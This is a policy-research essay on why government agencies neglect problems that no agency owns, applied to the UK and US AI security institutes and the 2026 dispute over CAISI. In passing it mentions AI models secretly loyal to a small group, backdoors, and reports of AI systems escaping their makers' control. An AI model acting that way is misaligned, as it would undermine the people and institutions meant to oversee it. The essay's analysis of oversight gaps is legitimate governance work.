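Each country's border service, by contrast, depends on how well the others do their job, because the Schengen agreements removed checks at most internal borders. A migrant who enters through Greece may later claim asylum in Sweden or Germany. Frontex gives extra people and money to a national service under pressure, which stays in charge of its own border.

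Europol tried to win over the police by publicising its successes. Busuioc points out that this may have made things worse, since every Europol success in a national case was a reminder that the national force had not solved it alone.

The comparison is persuasive but small. It relies on documents and 21 interviews, mostly with agency directors, senior staff and board members, so much of the evidence about why detectives hold back data comes from the people at Europol who wanted it. The two fields also differ in other ways, since European countries had already integrated border management more deeply than policing, and Frontex had more tangible help to offer. Busuioc partly answers this with evidence from within Frontex. When policymakers considered changes that would have made Frontex more of a competitor to the national services, those services began to show the same protectiveness as the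 police. This second comparison keeps the agency and the field constant, although the services may also have disliked the changes for other reasons, such as the loss of national control.

### A model and an experiment on turf wars

Turf wars are hard to observe because officials rarely admit to keeping a rival out of a project. In *Turf Wars* (working paper 2016, journal version 2017), Herrera, Reuben and Ting therefore built a mathematical model and tested it in a laboratory.

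One motivating case comes from Wilson's earlier research on the US Drug Enforcement Administration. The agency gave its regional offices money for undercover drug purchases, and regions with more significant arrests got more. A heroin ring running from Mexico through Detroit to Boston and New York might concern six regions at once. Each office had a reason to keep its informants to itself, although the agents could have built a better case together.

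In the model, one agent, the originator, controls a project and has a partner who could help. The originator can keep the project, hand it over or share it. Anyone with access to the project then decides whether to work on it. Both agents benefit from the project's total output, but they also compete for a prize, such as a promotion or public recognition. If both have access, each agent's payoff is

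mX + βXω − k

Here X is total output, m is the value each agent places on output, βX is the size of the prize, and k is the amount that working subtracts from an agent's payoff. An agent wins the prize with probability ω, which rises with the agent's own contribution and falls with the partner's. Sharing the project increases X but makes the originator less likely to win. Herrera and colleagues call it a turf war when the originator keeps the project even though sharing would leave the two agents better off in total. They assume that nobody above the agents can order them to share.

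In the experiment, 192 paid volunteers at Columbia University played 60 rounds with changing, anonymous partners. The partner's productivity was always 0.95 on a scale from zero to one, while the originator's was 0.55, 0.75 or 0.95. The researchers kept the total reward for output constant and set the share that came from the competitive prize at 15%, 50%, 80% or 95%. For simplicity, they divided the prize in proportion to ω instead of awarding it to one winner.

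The payoffs for an originator with a productivity of 0.75 show where the conflict comes from. When the prize makes up 80% of the reward and both agents work, sharing earns the originator about 51 points and keeping the project earns about 37. When the prize makes up 95%, sharing earns 42 and keeping the project earns 58. Sharing would earn the pair about 206 points in total, compared with 65 if the originator works alone, but the originator does not receive the difference.

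Participants behaved much as predicted. Originators of middling productivity kept the project at most 8% of the time when the prize was 80% of the reward or less, and 84% of the time when it was 95%. The weakest and strongest originators kept it at most 9% of the time at any prize level, because a weak originator cannot produce much alone and a strong one has little to fear from a partner. Pairs earned on average 89% of the highest possible total where the model predicted collaboration, and 31% where it predicted a turf war.

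Competition helped up to a point. When the prize was small, many participants did no work. Raising it made them work harder, until it was so large that middling originators stopped sharing. Someone designing an agency's incentives would therefore want moderate rivalry.

The evidence for the turf war itself comes from only one of the twelve combinations of productivity and prize, which each participant faced in about five rounds. The volunteers earned an average of about $23, and a lost case or a smaller budget may matter more to a real official. The experiment shows that competition for credit can be enough to stop people from sharing, but not how often this happens in government.

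Competition for credit also explains withheld information and duplicated effort better than it explains problems that nobody works on. In the experimental turf war, the originator still does the work, but alone and less productively. Within the turf research, Wilson's and Busuioc's observations that officials avoid tasks far from their core mission are more useful for explaining neglect.

### Agencies with too many goals

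An agency may also neglect a problem that legislators have clearly assigned to it. In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), the legal scholar Eric Biber examined agencies whose goals conflict. Officials in such agencies tend to concentrate on the goals that define their mission and that outsiders can measure, at the expense of others. In the standard example of the US Forest Service, the amount of timber sold in a year is easy to count, but improvement in a forest's health is much harder to measure. If selling timber harms wildlife, officials who want to look successful have a reason to favour timber sales.

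One remedy is to move the neglected goal to a separate agency. Another is to give a second agency the right to review the first one's actions. Both create an advocate for the goal, but they also add another regulator, which brings back some of the problems Buzbee describes.

Christopher Carrigan studied the same difficulty in *Structured to Fail?* (2017), focusing on the US Minerals Management Service, which leased seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue and regulated drilling safety. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill in 2010, critics said that the agency's interest in revenue had weakened its attention to safety, and the government split it up. Carrigan found that regulators with other kinds of work to do tend to perform worse than more specialised ones. But he was wary of splitting agencies as a general cure, because related tasks need coordination, which is usually harder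 between two agencies than within one. Politicians and the public had also wanted more offshore oil, and this pressure would have existed under any structure.

Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi are more optimistic about shared responsibility. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), they note that Congress often gives several agencies overlapping or closely related powers, sometimes deliberately. Overlap can bring in different kinds of expertise and provide a backup if one agency fails. They propose managing it through duties to consult, formal agreements between agencies, joint rules and coordination by the White House. In 2010, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency, which had authority over greenhouse gases, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which had authority over fuel economy, issued joint standards for cars. Carmakers would otherwise have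 faced two separate sets of rules for largely the same engineering problem.

The car regulators' joint programme qualifies Buzbee's theory. Several regulators can manage a shared problem if each has a clear legal duty and somebody with authority over them wants them to cooperate. Both car regulators had statutory powers that applied directly to the problem, and the president supported their programme. If agencies have no such duty, they may have little to coordinate even if they formally agree to consult each other.

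### The opposite prediction

Public choice theory applies economists' assumption of self-interest to politicians and officials, and many of its followers expect too much regulation. The economist William Niskanen made the best-known argument about agencies in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He reasoned that the head of a bureau gains salary, prestige and influence as the budget grows, and knows much more than legislators about what the work costs. The head will therefore ask for more money and more tasks than the public needs, and should be eager to take on problems that no agency owns.

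Hoover's refusals count against a strong version of this claim. A defender of Niskanen could fairly reply that the tasks came with too little money or put the existing budget at risk, so even someone who wanted to expand would have good reason to refuse them. But this reply makes the theory harder to test unless the analyst says in advance which tasks are worth having. Testing Wilson's theory also requires predictions made in advance, because almost any refusal can be explained afterwards as a defence of autonomy.

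Buzbee thinks neglect and overregulation can follow each other. While a problem is diffuse, regulators get little credit for addressing it and risk little blame for ignoring it, so they leave it alone. When a disaster focuses public attention on the problem, officials get more credit for acting and have to explain themselves if they don't. Regulation therefore tends to be intermittent and sometimes strict, with the strict rules often coming after a crisis.

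The change can be abrupt, as the last row of the table of payoffs shows. When B rises from 100 to 300, the gain for each of the five regulators moves from −35 to 5. All five now have a reason to act, but without coordination they may write five overlapping sets of rules. Someone who studied only the period after the crisis would see agencies competing for territory and might conclude that Niskanen was right.

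The timing of agencies' actions is therefore important evidence. It supports Niskanen if officials claim an unowned problem while it is still obscure, and Buzbee if they ignore it for years and then rush in together after a disaster. Governments' response to the 2008 financial crisis is one case to check.

### Observations that would separate the theories

Each explanation implies a different reaction to an unowned problem and a different change that would end the neglect.

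| Explanation | What agencies should do | What should make them act |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory commons | Refer the problem to one another, then produce overlapping rules after a crisis | Naming one agency as clearly responsible |
| Turf and reputation | Claim tasks close to their core mission, withhold information from rivals and decline unfamiliar tasks | Making the task part of an agency's distinctive role |
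| Too many goals | Accept the duty on paper but put staff and money into goals that are easier to measure | Giving the goal its own agency, budget or reviewer |
| Budget-seeking | Ask for the task and the money before any crisis | Little is necessary, because the territory is attractive already |

Some of these reactions are hard to tell apart from outside. If an agency is silent about a problem, any of the first three rows could explain it, or the agency may want to act but lack the legal power or the specialists. A fight between two agencies over a task fits both the turf and the budget-seeking explanations. For instance, the political struggle over the US agency that tests AI models doesn't support either explanation unless we know which tasks the contenders wanted and which they were content to lose.

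Finke (2020), in *Turf wars in government administration*, shows one way to use ordinary records to distinguish between officials' motives. Finke studies how departments of the European Commission contribute to each other's policy proposals. Managers who care about the quality of policy should cooperate efficiently, while those competing for turf should waste resources. The pattern of cooperation can therefore be evidence of motive even if no official admits to one.

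The tasks an agency turns down are better evidence of its motives than its silence. Refusing a new task that comes with a generous budget is hard to reconcile with Niskanen's account. If the agency refuses even though the law would make it solely responsible for the task, having to share credit cannot be the reason either, and concern for its core mission becomes the likelier explanation. If it accepts the task but assigns only two of its several hundred staff to it, Biber's account fits best.

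## What are the AI security institutes told to work on?

The published mandates of the UK and US security institutes don't require either to deal with power concentration or races between developers. The UK institute's mission is broad enough for its staff to study both if they choose. CAISI, the US institute, has narrower tasks, and the only competition its staff are supposed to measure is between countries. Both institutes ease one cause of governance failure by giving officials knowledge about AI systems that companies would otherwise keep to themselves.

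### The UK institute

The UK government set up its institute in November 2023 by making an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, permanent. The founding policy paper was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). In its foreword, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, warned that AI could "further concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few". The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. According to Government Business' *UK launches AI Safety Institute*, it would explore all the risks, from bias and misinformation to the most extreme.

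The work plan does not include Donelan's warning about power. The paper lists four areas for early evaluations: help with hacking, weapons and other misuse; societal impacts; the security of AI systems and their safeguards; and loss of human control. Societal impacts come closest to covering the warning, since they include effects on democracy and on trust in institutions. But the evaluations were to examine how AI systems affect people, for instance through manipulation or biased answers, not who owns the systems. The paper also mentions competitive pressures as one reason why outsiders know so little about AI companies. It therefore mentions both risks but gives no one the job of studying them. The list was expected to grow, and the paper suggests research on "diffuse and hard-to-measure effects" of AI on society.

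In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the new Labour government, changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. In its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government dropped two subjects, saying the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

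Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. This does not match the 2023 list, which included bias, but it may fairly describe what staff had been doing. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, was "deeply concerned" about the change. The change did not affect power concentration, which had never been on the list.

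The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025 and the most recent agenda on its blog, covers six risk domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. In choosing what to study, staff consider whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it particularly worse, and whether a government research body is best placed to work on solutions. A reckless race between developers might well meet the first criterion but is less likely to meet the last, because the solution is more likely to be a rule or an agreement than a research result.

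In July 2026 the UK Prime Minister broke up the science department and moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy. According to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, a new AI Taskforce is meant to drive that strategy and unlock AI's opportunities for growth. The institute now describes its own mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding" of the dangers of advanced AI. This wording permits work on structural risks but doesn't require it, so the institute's leaders and the ministers above them decide whether to do it.

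### The US institute

The US Commerce Department created its AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023 to support an executive order by President Biden, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). In May 2024 the department gave the institute three goals, which were to advance the science of AI safety, to spread good practice, and to support institutions and coordination around AI safety. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* used "coordination" to mean cooperation within and between countries on matters such as metrics and test methods, though the word could in principle have also covered help for companies that wanted to slow down together.

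On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaunched the institute as CAISI. In the announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI became industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

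The word "demonstrable" rules out many risks. A tester can demonstrate a biological risk by asking a model for help with a pathogen and having specialists grade the answers. Nobody can demonstrate in advance that concentrated computing power will weaken a democracy or that a race will end in disaster, because the evidence is historical, economic or theoretical. The wording leaves some room, since "such as" makes the three fields examples, and a determined director could argue that a documented cut in safety testing is demonstrable. But these evaluations concern the capabilities of AI systems, not company decisions such as cutting safety tests.

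Two other tasks bear on structural risks. CAISI is to assess "the state of international AI competition", and a March presentation by NIST (2026) lists tracking US-China competition among CAISI's focus areas. In practice, CAISI staff have tested Chinese models and compared them with American ones. This work measures who is ahead, whereas studying racing as a danger would mean examining what the rivalry leads each side to do. Measuring who is ahead might even encourage a race, if the results persuade politicians that a rival is catching up.

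CAISI must also represent the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. Its staff could still report that US rules are too weak, but that would be awkward for an agency that has to oppose some foreign rules.

CAISI's control, leadership and funding have been in dispute since April 2026, but its published tasks have hardly changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, titled with the name the center adopted that autumn, lists nearly the same tasks as Lutnick did, with "SI" in place of "AI".

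### How the design excludes structural risks

Testers at both institutes usually evaluate one model at a time. If four developers each submit a model and none shows a dangerous ability, staff have learned nothing about whether one of those developers is buying up the industry's chips. Some of their work compares models across the market. The AI Security Institute reported on its blog in 2026 that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A wide gap matters for power concentration because it leaves the most capable AI in fewer hands, but the institute presented the result as a finding about cyber capabilities.

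The institutes usually rely on capability tests, which could help with one route to concentrated power. In the coup scenario of Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, AI systems obey a small group, and testers could look for signs of that loyalty. CAISI is told to look for backdoors, hidden ways to trigger or control a system's behaviour, but only in the systems of foreign adversaries. A model secretly loyal to an American executive or official would fall outside that task. And no test of a model would reveal that a company had cut its safety checks to beat a rival, because the evidence is in schedules, budgets and emails.

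Institute staff see unreleased models only if companies let them. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the US institute signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google, Microsoft, and xAI signed in May 2026. According to NIST's March presentation, its agreements with leading developers include access to models before and after release, confidential sharing of results, and permission to attack a model in ways that the terms of service normally forbid. The presentation does not mention a right to see a company's testing schedule or its plans for competing with rivals.

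Neither mandate includes the power to make binding rules. The UK institute's founders wrote that it was not a regulator, would not be responsible for release decisions, and would not declare any system safe. CAISI helps companies develop voluntary standards. Advice can be enough when the problem lies in one model, because a developer that learns of a weak safeguard can fix it and will often benefit from doing so. But a developer that takes advice to slow down falls behind its rivals unless they slow down too, and neither institute can guarantee that they will.

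### Could an institute find out whether a race is shortening safety tests?

Suppose four developers now spend three weeks testing each new model, down from eight weeks two years ago. An institute that wanted to find out whether competition caused the drop, and to respond, would need to take five steps.

1. Its staff would have to notice the change. They know how many days they themselves had with each model before release. The UK institute could follow up the pattern under its general mission. CAISI's director would first have to explain how the question fits a mandate about capabilities, security and international competition.
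2. They would need the companies' own records, including those for models that the institute never received. Any company could refuse, and a company with something to hide would have the most reason to.
3. They would have to work out whether less time meant less testing. This is where their expertise would help most. The UK institute has released a tool that ends an evaluation early once the result is precise enough, so a shorter test is not always a worse one. It has also found that AI agents can do more when testers give them more computing power, so a cheap test can miss dangerous abilities.
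4. They would have to find the cause. The companies might have automated their tests, run out of specialists or rushed to beat a competitor. To tell these apart, staff would need interviews and internal messages, which they cannot demand.
5. Somebody would have to make the companies restore the lost weeks. Neither institute can order a minimum testing period. The UK institute's founders suggested that it could act as a "trusted intermediary" for information that competition law makes firms reluctant to share. An agreement among the four to wait longer would still raise the antitrust problem.

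If one company refused to hand over its records, the institute would have to stop at the second step with a partial answer at best. If all four cooperated fully, it could finish the fourth step and publish a useful report, but it could not force anyone to act on the findings.

### What the institutes study beyond security

The UK AI Security Institute has worked on more than security. Its research agenda made societal resilience a new activity for 2025 and listed possible large-scale risks, including overreliance on AI, unstable markets and employment changes that threaten economic stability. In July 2025 the institute's *Navigating the uncharted* set four priorities for this work: dependence on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and other crime, and financial instability caused by interacting AI agents.

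The last of these is a structural risk by Shah and colleagues' definition, because many agents could cause a crash while each works as its makers intended, so the institute does study some structural risks. It chose harms that it believed it could "feasibly track, monitor, and mitigate against", which is a sensible way for a new team to begin and fits Biber's observation that agencies favour goals they can measure.

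The institute also offered grants of up to £200,000 for outside research on systemic AI safety in October 2024 and announced 20 recipients the following April. Its own researchers have studied how people use chatbots for political information, and they published large experiments on AI persuasion in *Science* in December 2025. Persuasive AI could help someone gain political power, and the institute's research agenda mentions subtle manipulation for "commercial or political ends". But these studies mainly measure how AI affects the people who talk to it, rather than how many companies control the chatbots.

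A less visible team at the AI Security Institute comes closer to working on structural risks. A 2025 job advertisement, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, describes a group that investigates where AI is heading and what governments should prepare for. The team sought people with knowledge of labour markets, loss of control, computing supply or geopolitics to help write briefs for senior decision makers. Someone in that job could easily write about an international AI race or the ownership of chips.

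No current published programme of either institute names power concentration or racing between developers as a risk to study. Neither risk appears in the UK AI Security Institute's descriptions of its research domains, its current list of research areas, or the titles and summaries on its blog up to late October 2026. CAISI's tasks include assessing international competition, but not studying it as a risk. Its publications, as NIST lists them up to December 2026, are mostly model evaluations, agreements and guidance on measurement. A longer report may discuss these risks without mentioning them in its title or summary, and the UK institute acknowledges that some of its research objectives are too sensitive to publish. Officials may therefore have received private advice on these risks, which could inform ministers but which outsiders could not use to hold anyone responsible.

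### The international network

Ten governments and institutions launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement, the network set four priorities: research, testing, guidance on matters such as how to interpret tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). It also wanted those countries to share in the benefits of AI. This aim touches on the unfair distribution of benefits, which the AI Risk Repository groups with power centralization.

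In December 2025 the members dropped "Safety" from the network's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator.

The network's first guidance document followed in July 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as advice for independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping records. Singapore's institute separately wrote about how to test whole AI systems instead of only the models inside them, which widens the unit of study slightly but not to companies or states. The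 network plans to work on AI agents next.

Better measurement could help rival governments make a deal about dangerous capabilities, since they would have to agree on how to detect them. The network does not try to negotiate such a deal, and China, the rival that CAISI tracks, is not a member.

### The case for narrow mandates

A practical argument for narrow mandates is that testing whether a model can break into a computer network takes rare skills, and a team that also had to study market power, elections and arms races might do all of this work badly. The UK institute employs more than 100 technical staff on a budget of £66 million a year. But it has already hired social scientists, so it could presumably recruit a few economists and political scientists too. The need for rare skills is a reason to add subjects slowly and with extra money.

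A better argument is that companies, which can refuse to cooperate, might share less if the same officials were also collecting evidence that they had grown too powerful. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which testers need to see what a model can do. The concern about losing this cooperation is plausible but untested. The limited evidence from Britain is encouraging, since Microsoft's May 2026 partnership with the UK institute covers societal resilience as well as dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

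Defenders can also point out that the institutes have survived political change. The US institute kept its core mission under a new name, which MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw as a sign of support from both political parties, from industry and from the public. A group of federal agencies that the institute had brought together to test AI for national security risks also survived the refounding, and had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST. The UK institute has survived changes of government and name, and the break-up of its parent department.

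The institutes may have had to change their work to survive, though. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, interprets the American change as a move from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. Neither country has had a comparable institute with a broad mandate, so nobody knows whether one would have fared worse.

The argument from survival is especially uncomfortable when applied to power concentration, because the people gaining power may be in the government that pays for the institute. Staff in the Cabinet Office or the Commerce Department would be investigating their own superiors. A security focus spares them that conflict, but it also means that the officials with the best access to advanced AI are not told to watch for this danger. The argument is more convincing as a reason not to make the institutes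 regulators than as a reason to keep them from collecting evidence. The UK institute's work on societal resilience suggests that a security institute can study wider risks without losing its funding or its access to models.

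## What has the struggle over the US AI testing agency been about?

In 2026 the White House, the Commerce Department and the security agencies all had a stake in CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models. Officials disagreed over who should lead it, who should review the most powerful models and how much to tell the public about the results. No public evidence suggests that any of them asked to monitor power concentration or racing between developers.

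### A director who lasted four days

In April the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. He started on a Monday and had lost the job by Thursday. *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (Slashdot, 2026), which summarises Washington Post reporting, attributes the decision to White House officials who worried about his time at Anthropic, a company that had been fighting the administration for months. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department selected Chris Fall instead while Burns was still in the process of joining. Both accounts could be true, since Commerce may have turned to Fall because the White House objected to Burns.

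At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Office of Science and Technology Policy director Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to manage CAISI jointly with the department. The invitation became public only in October, when The Information reported it, citing a senior Commerce official, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed its report. It is unclear whether Lutnick made the offer before or after Burns left, so it could have been a request for help or a concession.

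Testing was also becoming more important. Anthropic had restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. By early May the administration was considering executive action on cybersecurity and a requirement that new models get government clearance before release, according to reports cited in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The next day CAISI announced its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI looked like the natural agency to run any new system of review.

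### The June order

President Trump gave the leading role to others. On 2 June he signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which put three bodies in charge of a new review process. They were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, and the cybersecurity agency in the Department of Homeland Security. They had 60 days to set up the process, which has two parts:

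- **Classified benchmarking.** Officials measure how good AI models are at hacking and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models are above it.
- **Voluntary early access.** A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. Officials and the developer choose those partners together.

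The order does not mention CAISI. The three lead bodies must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, when they design the process, but the officials the NSA director must consult about individual models do not include Commerce. The benchmarking covers only cyber abilities, so the order did not change CAISI's work on biological and chemical weapons.

The order also expressly denies any authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that Politico had published a nearly identical draft on 22 May. Officials had probably dropped the idea of compulsory clearance by then. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) described the result as an "early look" at powerful models.

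The order does not address concentrated power or races between developers. A company could buy most of the world's AI chips and cut its safety testing to a few days without changing whether the order covers its models. The order's stated aims include "global AI dominance", which treats international rivalry as something to win.

One provision does affect how power is distributed. If officials and a developer decide which organisations get a powerful model first, they give those organisations a head start. The order's stated purpose for early access is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. It does not require anyone to consider how the choice of partners would affect competition or the balance of power between companies and the public.

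### The instruction to stop publishing

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the story, describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much of the work the public sees. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), a less established source, names Cairncross among the officials who gave the instruction. At the end of June, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios asking them to let CAISI resume publishing, which suggests Budd also thought the decision lay with the White House.

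The halt was partial. NIST lists assessments of at least three Chinese models after the instruction: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 together in July and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. CAISI has also published guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing.

In an August letter to Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration's own AI Action Plan had asked for that research. Khanna (2026) also cited reports that CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies, and asked Lutnick to explain.

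Both politicians defended CAISI's publications mainly as a way to help the US compete with other countries. The full title of the press release from Sen. Ted Budd's office, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), goes on to mention America's "competitive edge", and most of Khanna's letter is about Chinese models. So even CAISI's defenders in Congress wanted better information about who was ahead in the race, and did not ask how the race was affecting safety.

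### A bill to put the centre into law

The executive branch created CAISI and can rename it or change its tasks without a vote in Congress. On 25 June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, to establish CAISI by statute. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials.

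Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for fiscal 2026. The bill would authorise up to $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million but withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher budget and promised to settle the amount later.

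After a committee vote, the bill would still need to pass both chambers and get the president's signature. In November the centre's allocation was still $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The committee came closer to addressing power concentration with another bill at the same meeting. It voted 29 to 0 to approve a permanent National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power, data and tools for researchers and students. Obernolte worried that, as computing needs grow, advanced research might happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. Giving universities computing power could make AI research a little less concentrated, but it would not require any official to monitor how concentrated the industry is becoming.

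### Another resignation and an unpublished framework

Fall resigned in July, three months after taking over. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, but Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House ousted both Fall and Burns. Arvind Raman, who had been director of NIST for three weeks, became acting director. The department expected to announce a permanent successor within weeks, but the centre still had none in early November.

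The framework for early access was ready by its deadline in early August. Officials briefed companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on it but said they would not publish it. Firms that missed the briefing might not join a voluntary scheme whose terms they cannot read, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The secrecy therefore favours the largest developers, which know the terms. Open-weight models were exempt at the time, though Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering whether to include them.

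### The September accord and the new name

On 29 September Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord. The same day he signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal documents (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), adopting the president's term but gaining no new powers.

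*Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the accord is separate from the order. Trump wanted "tremendous self-policing" from the companies after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president spoke at the launch of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

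Such an accord could in principle ease a race if each company trusted the others to keep to it, but by November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. A voluntary accord also cannot suspend the Sherman Act, so companies that used this one to agree on a slower pace would still risk an antitrust suit.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) adds Vice President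 JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

The president's post tasks the Force with coordinating the government's work on AI so that the United States keeps its lead over other countries, and with consulting consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. Trump also promised that it would protect Americans' interests and improve their lives, but The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) points out that he did not specify its powers or any oversight. The White House said in November that Trump had "formally established" the Force. No order or charter setting out its authority appears to be public.

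These tasks include neither concentrated power nor the dangers of racing. The members could discuss both under a broad promise to protect Americans' interests, but they would not have to, and the only measurable goal is American leadership.

Ferguson's membership brings the head of a competition authority into the group. The FTC keeps its legal powers over mergers and monopolies, but the Force does not gain them when he joins. His two roles could also conflict. If a large American developer wanted to buy a smaller one, an FTC official would ask whether the deal harmed competition, while a member of the Force might welcome a stronger rival to Chinese companies.

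The White House also commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council could choose to cover structural risks, but an advisory report would not make any agency responsible for them.

### Which tasks did the agencies want?

Much of the evidence about the struggle over the agency comes from anonymous officials defending their own side. The decisions show more clearly where control moved.

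| Task | Who gained control | Sign of a contest |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing CAISI's leaders and directing its staff | White House offices, at the expense of the Commerce Department | Burns's removal and complaints about coordination |
| Deciding which models have dangerous hacking abilities | The director of the NSA | A reported fight over who reviews models |
| Deciding which test results the public sees | White House officials | The instruction to CAISI and protests from Congress |
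| Coordinating the search for software flaws | The Treasury | None apparent |
| Coordinating federal AI policy | The Super Intelligence Force | None apparent |

No agency publicly tried to find out whether rivalry was shortening safety tests, or to track how the ownership of AI was changing the balance of political power. No agency claimed responsibility for checking that companies keep to the September accord either.

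Governance failure is harder to place because the struggle over the agency was partly an example of it. For months the main federal testing centre had no permanent director and published less about the models it tested. Those who raised this publicly were mostly members of Congress, who could ask questions but had no duty to fix the problem.

### Turf or ordinary centralisation?

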